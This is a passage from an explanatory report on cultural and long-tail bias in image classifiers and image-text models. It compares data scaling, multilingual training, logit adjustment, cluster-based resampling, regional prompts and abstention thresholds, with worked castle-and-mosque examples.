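| Dollar Street, naming the place | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that increasing the training data tenfold, to 100 billion pairs, does little for Western-oriented tests but substantially improves results on culturally diverse ones. The gains on the diverse tests are statistically significant as a group, but the large ones are in identifying where a picture came from. Scores for naming landmarks and household objects rose by 0.1 to 1.3 points, similar to the 0.7-point rise on ImageNet.

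The gap between rich and poor homes hardly changed either. When the number of pairs grew from ten billion to 100 billion, the gap went from 33.0 points to 32.1 in the largest model and from 29.8 to 30.4 in a smaller one. Changing the mix of captions, as Pouget and colleagues did, narrowed the gap more than collecting ten times as much data with the same mix. The two groups used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the kinds of picture in a collection matter more than its size once the collection is very large.

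Wang and colleagues also raised the share of seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Maori, from 0.8% of the data combined to 1% each. For Maori, this meant showing the same pictures about a thousand times as often. Matching images with captions improved considerably in those languages and got slightly worse in others. Training on English pairs selected with CLIP gave better results on Western-oriented tests than training on a random English sample of the same size, but worse results on culturally diverse tests.

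The loss on ImageNet is avoidable, at least for a large model with more training. Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025) describes image-text models that Meta's AI research laboratory trained on captions in 329 languages. In the worldwide data, 44% of the pairs were English, so a model trained for the usual time processed less than half as much English as before. The researchers therefore also trained one for 2.3 times as long, which restored the amount of English:

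| Training data | Pairs processed | ImageNet | Landmarks | Dollar Street | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 13 billion | 80.4 | 52.8 | 37.2 | 93.4 |
| Other languages only | 17 billion | 71.4 | 68.6 | 35.7 | 91.7 |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5 | 65.8 | 37.2 | 94.3 |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3 | 69.0 | 37.9 | 93.4 |

With equal training, the worldwide data raised the landmark score by 13 points and lowered the ImageNet score by less than 1 point. With the longer training, the ImageNet score rose slightly instead. A smaller model still lost 0.7 points on ImageNet after the longer training, which Meta FAIR attributes to the model's limited capacity.

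Landmark accuracy followed the data closely, as one would expect if a model needs pictures of a particular tower together with its name, but accuracy on Dollar Street's household objects barely changed. The web may have few pictures of poor homes in any language, or the awkward Dollar Street labels may keep scores down whatever a model learns. None of these experiments counted pictures of individual landmarks or tested whether models label unusual mosques "mosque", so they support the shortage explanation more firmly for landmark names than for building types.

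Worldwide data can improve coverage and teach an image-text model names that English captions never mention, but it also needs balancing. The Meta researchers capped how many image-text pairs a common concept could contribute, so that "cat" would not crowd out "Taipei 101". A small model scored 61.1% on ImageNet when they applied the English cap to every language and 64.7% when they set a separate cap for each language.

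### Subtracting the prior

When new pictures are unavailable, a classifier's scores can still be corrected for unequal class counts. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, start from what one wants to minimise. Ordinary error is the share of pictures a classifier gets wrong. If 90% of the pictures show castles, a classifier that always answers "castle" has an error of only 10%. The balanced error instead averages the error rates of the $L$ classes:

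$$\text{balanced error} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} P(\text{answer} \neq k \mid \text{true class is } k)$$

The same classifier gets no castles and all the mosques wrong, so its balanced error is 50%.

To minimise the balanced error, a classifier should treat all classes as equally common and choose the one in which the picture's features are most likely, meaning the class with the largest $P(x \mid k)$. By Bayes' rule this is proportional to $P(k \mid x)/\pi_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the class prior. Since an ordinary classifier's estimate of $P(k \mid x)$ is proportional to $e^{z_k}$, taking logarithms gives

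$$\text{answer} = \arg\max_k \left[\, z_k - \log \pi_k \,\right]$$

In the earlier example, with 9,000 castles and 1,000 mosques, an ambiguous picture got 75% for "castle" and 25% for "mosque". Up to a constant, the scores are log 0.75 = −0.29 and log 0.25 = −1.39. Subtracting the log of each class's share of the training data, log 0.9 for "castle" and log 0.1 for "mosque", gives −0.18 and 0.92. This changes the difference between the scores by log 9, or about 2.2, in favor of "mosque", which now gets 75%, as it would if the classes were the same size.

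Menon and colleagues multiply the correction by an adjustable factor, because real networks' probabilities are often too high or too low. They also describe a version for training, which adds $\log \pi_k$ to each score inside the loss. The network's scores then don't have to account for the class counts, so the user can take its answers without correcting them.

Menon and colleagues point out weaknesses in two older remedies. The first, counting each mosque nine times as much in the loss, does little once a network fits every training picture almost perfectly, because the loss is then close to zero and stays close to zero when multiplied by nine. The second, used by Kang, Xie and colleagues, is to even out the lengths of the classes' weight vectors. Menon and colleagues tested the assumption behind it by training the same network with two optimisers on small long-tailed datasets. With SGD,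 common classes had longer vectors. With Adam, a relative of AdamW, the lengths were either unrelated to class size or greater for rare classes, so evening them out would not help. Subtracting the log prior does not depend on vector length.

*How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) gives results for a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, in which the largest class had 100 times as many pictures as the smallest. All three methods below used the same kind of data augmentation, and the figures are percentages correct:

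| Correction | All classes | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing every class equally often | 45.8 | 64.3 | 49.7 | 18.2 |
| Logit adjustment | 47.2 | 62.4 | 48.8 | 26.1 |
| Both | 45.0 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 31.4 |

Logit adjustment did better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones. Combining it with equal sampling of the classes overcorrected. Equal sampling already removes the advantage castles get from being more common, so subtracting the prior as well favors mosques by nine to one. The classifier would then give the ambiguous picture a 96% probability of being a mosque.

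Later methods have mostly incorporated logit adjustment. *Prior2Posterior*, which corrects for the prior in the network's own outputs, added 0.2 to 1.5 points to six existing methods on ImageNet-LT and 0.4 to 1.7 points to six on iNaturalist 2018. The six ImageNet-LT methods ranged from about 50% to 58%, so the way a network trains now matters more than the latest refinement of its prior. Chung and Yu's score, which produced the labels "Maradona" and "Don Corleone", makes a similar correction for a vision-language model.

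This correction only repairs a skewed prior. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the correction assumes each class looks the same in training and in use, which is doubtful when a class has only a few training pictures. In the earlier example with equal classes but few sand-coloured mosques, the correction is the same for both classes, so "mosque" stays at 25%. Reweighting cannot supply varieties of mosque that nobody photographed, or add "synagogue" to a list of classes that lacks it. An ideal image-text model has no class prior in its scores, so the method has less to correct.

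Logit adjustment can also make a classifier worse. Before the correction, the classifier labelled all 240 ambiguous pictures "castle" and was wrong about 60. Afterwards it labels them all "mosque" and is wrong about 180. If the pictures in use have the same nine-to-one mix as the training data, the correction triples the errors on these pictures. The remedy is to add back the log of the class shares in use, $q_k$:

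$$z_k - \log \pi_k + \log q_k$$

In an archive where 30% of the buildings are mosques and the rest are castles, the classifier gives the ambiguous picture a 56% probability of being a mosque. If only 20% are mosques, the probability falls to 43%, and the classifier answers "castle" again. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) describes an earlier method, LADE, that adjusts to the test data's class shares in this way. The method requires knowing those shares, which an archive could estimate by labelling a random sample of its photographs.

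### Showing rare pictures more often

The caption studies could not show whether rare concepts were harder because they were rare. The DynamiCS method, from *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, comes closer to answering that question because it changes how often a model trains on certain pictures but not the pictures themselves.

DynamiCS first sorts the training images by appearance into 50,000 clusters and merges those that are nearly alike. If cluster $i$ contains $c_i$ pictures, the number it supplies in each pass through the data is

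$$S_i = T\,\frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}}$$

where $T$ is the total for the pass. With $\alpha = 1$, large clusters dominate as usual, and with $\alpha = 0$ every cluster supplies the same number. The researchers chose 0.2. Suppose there are just two clusters, with 9,000 castles and 1,000 mosques, and each pass uses 5,000 pictures. Ordinary random sampling would draw 4,500 castles and 500 mosques. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a pass has about 3,040 castles and 1,960 mosques. Each castle then appears in about one pass in three, while each mosque appears about twice per pass. A fresh draw for every pass means that the model still trains on all the castles eventually.

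The fairest comparison is with a model that trained on a fresh random half of the same data in each pass. On "Let It Wag!", the test of 290 rare concepts, that model was right 36.2% of the time and the DynamiCS model 46.5%. On ImageNet, they scored 66.2% and 69.2%. Both models processed the same number of pictures, so how often a concept appears in training evidently affects accuracy, apart from how hard the concept is to recognize. In a short trial of different settings, making all the clusters equal gave slightly worse results than $\alpha = 0.2$ on both tests.

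Average accuracy on the most common ImageNet classes barely fell. The trade-off is clearer on some specialised tests. Compared with training on one fixed random half of the data, DynamiCS raised accuracy on bird species from 50.7% to 65.2% and on a test of scenes from 62.9% to 65.4%, but lowered accuracy on car models from 83.7% to 74.7%. Web collections contain many car pictures, so the method may have cut them too heavily. The extra computing time is small. Training takes 95 hours of processor time instead of 90, plus about 24 hours to form clusters that later training runs can reuse.

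Because DynamiCS works with clusters instead of labels, it can reduce two of the faults. It makes the overall mix less skewed, and it can give more weight to a rare variety within a class if that variety forms its own cluster. Earthen mosques might form one, but they might also end up in a cluster with sand castles. The model would then train on both more often without getting much better at telling them apart. If the collection has only five earthen mosques, the model trains on the same five repeatedly.

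### Putting the region into the prompt

An image-text model can take a description in place of a bare class name. Someone sorting photographs from Mali could replace "a photo of a mosque" with "a photo of an earthen mosque with wooden beams in its walls". Location could also inform the choice between classes. For a region $r$, Bayes' rule becomes

$$P(k \mid x, r) \propto P(x \mid k, r)\,P(k \mid r)$$

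The first factor on the right is what the class looks like in that region, and the second is how common it is there. Suppose that 6% of the world's mosques have the features in a photograph, but 30% of mosques in the region do, and that 2% of castles have them in every region. Using the regional figure raises the evidence for "mosque" from 3:1 to 15:1, which is enough to overcome castles' 9:1 lead. If the region also has more mosques than castles, the second factor removes that lead.

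As with "ATM" and "cash machine", better wording can only draw on what a model has already learned. A model that has learned about mud walls and projecting beams from other buildings might recognise an earthen mosque from a description. The prompt can then supply a missing name and make up for some poor coverage, but no description will help if the encoder does not register the relevant features.

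Regional prompts also have risks. A concrete mosque in Mali's capital may match the plain word "mosque" better than it matches a description of an earthen one. One could keep both wordings and use whichever matches better, but then competing labels such as "castle" also need two wordings, or "mosque" gets an extra chance of being chosen. The method also requires the correct location. Zhang and Wang found that VLMs sometimes repeat a wrong place name from a hint.

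### Letting the model decline to answer

A model that gives no answer at least avoids calling a mosque a castle. If a correct label is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$ and no label is worth 0, then answering with probability $p$ of being right is worthwhile when $p - c(1-p) > 0$, or

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 4$, as in the tests by Kang, Setlur and colleagues, the threshold is 80%. The classifier then leaves all 240 ambiguous pictures unlabelled, which avoids 60 errors but also loses 180 correct answers.

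If a classifier gives a label only when its confidence reaches 80%, a skewed prior puts the smaller class at a disadvantage. With nine castles for every mosque, "mosque" reaches 80% only if the evidence favours it by at least 36 to 1, while "castle" reaches 80% even when the evidence favours "mosque" by 2 to 1. The classifier would therefore give no label to many mosques and confidently mislabel others. After logit adjustment, each class needs evidence of 4 to 1, so it makes sense to correct the prior before setting a threshold.

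Abstention can sometimes prevent a wrong label, but it does not fix the underlying problem of poor coverage or a missing label. A synagogue that gets 55% for "church" and 45% for "mosque" would go unlabelled, but the granary in the earlier example, which got 99% for "mosque", would still be mislabelled. Catching cases like the granary requires a separate measure of how much a picture differs from the training data.

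The unlabelled pictures would probably come disproportionately from places where models already perform worst. Greene and colleagues found that scene classifiers were less certain about poorer homes, so a single threshold would leave more of those homes without a label, though it would also block some insulting labels. An archive could set $c$ separately for each label. Setting it to 99 for "slum" would require a probability above 99%, while setting it to 1 for "kitchen" would require only 50%. The photographs without labels would go back to volunteers, who were already behind at Ajapaik.
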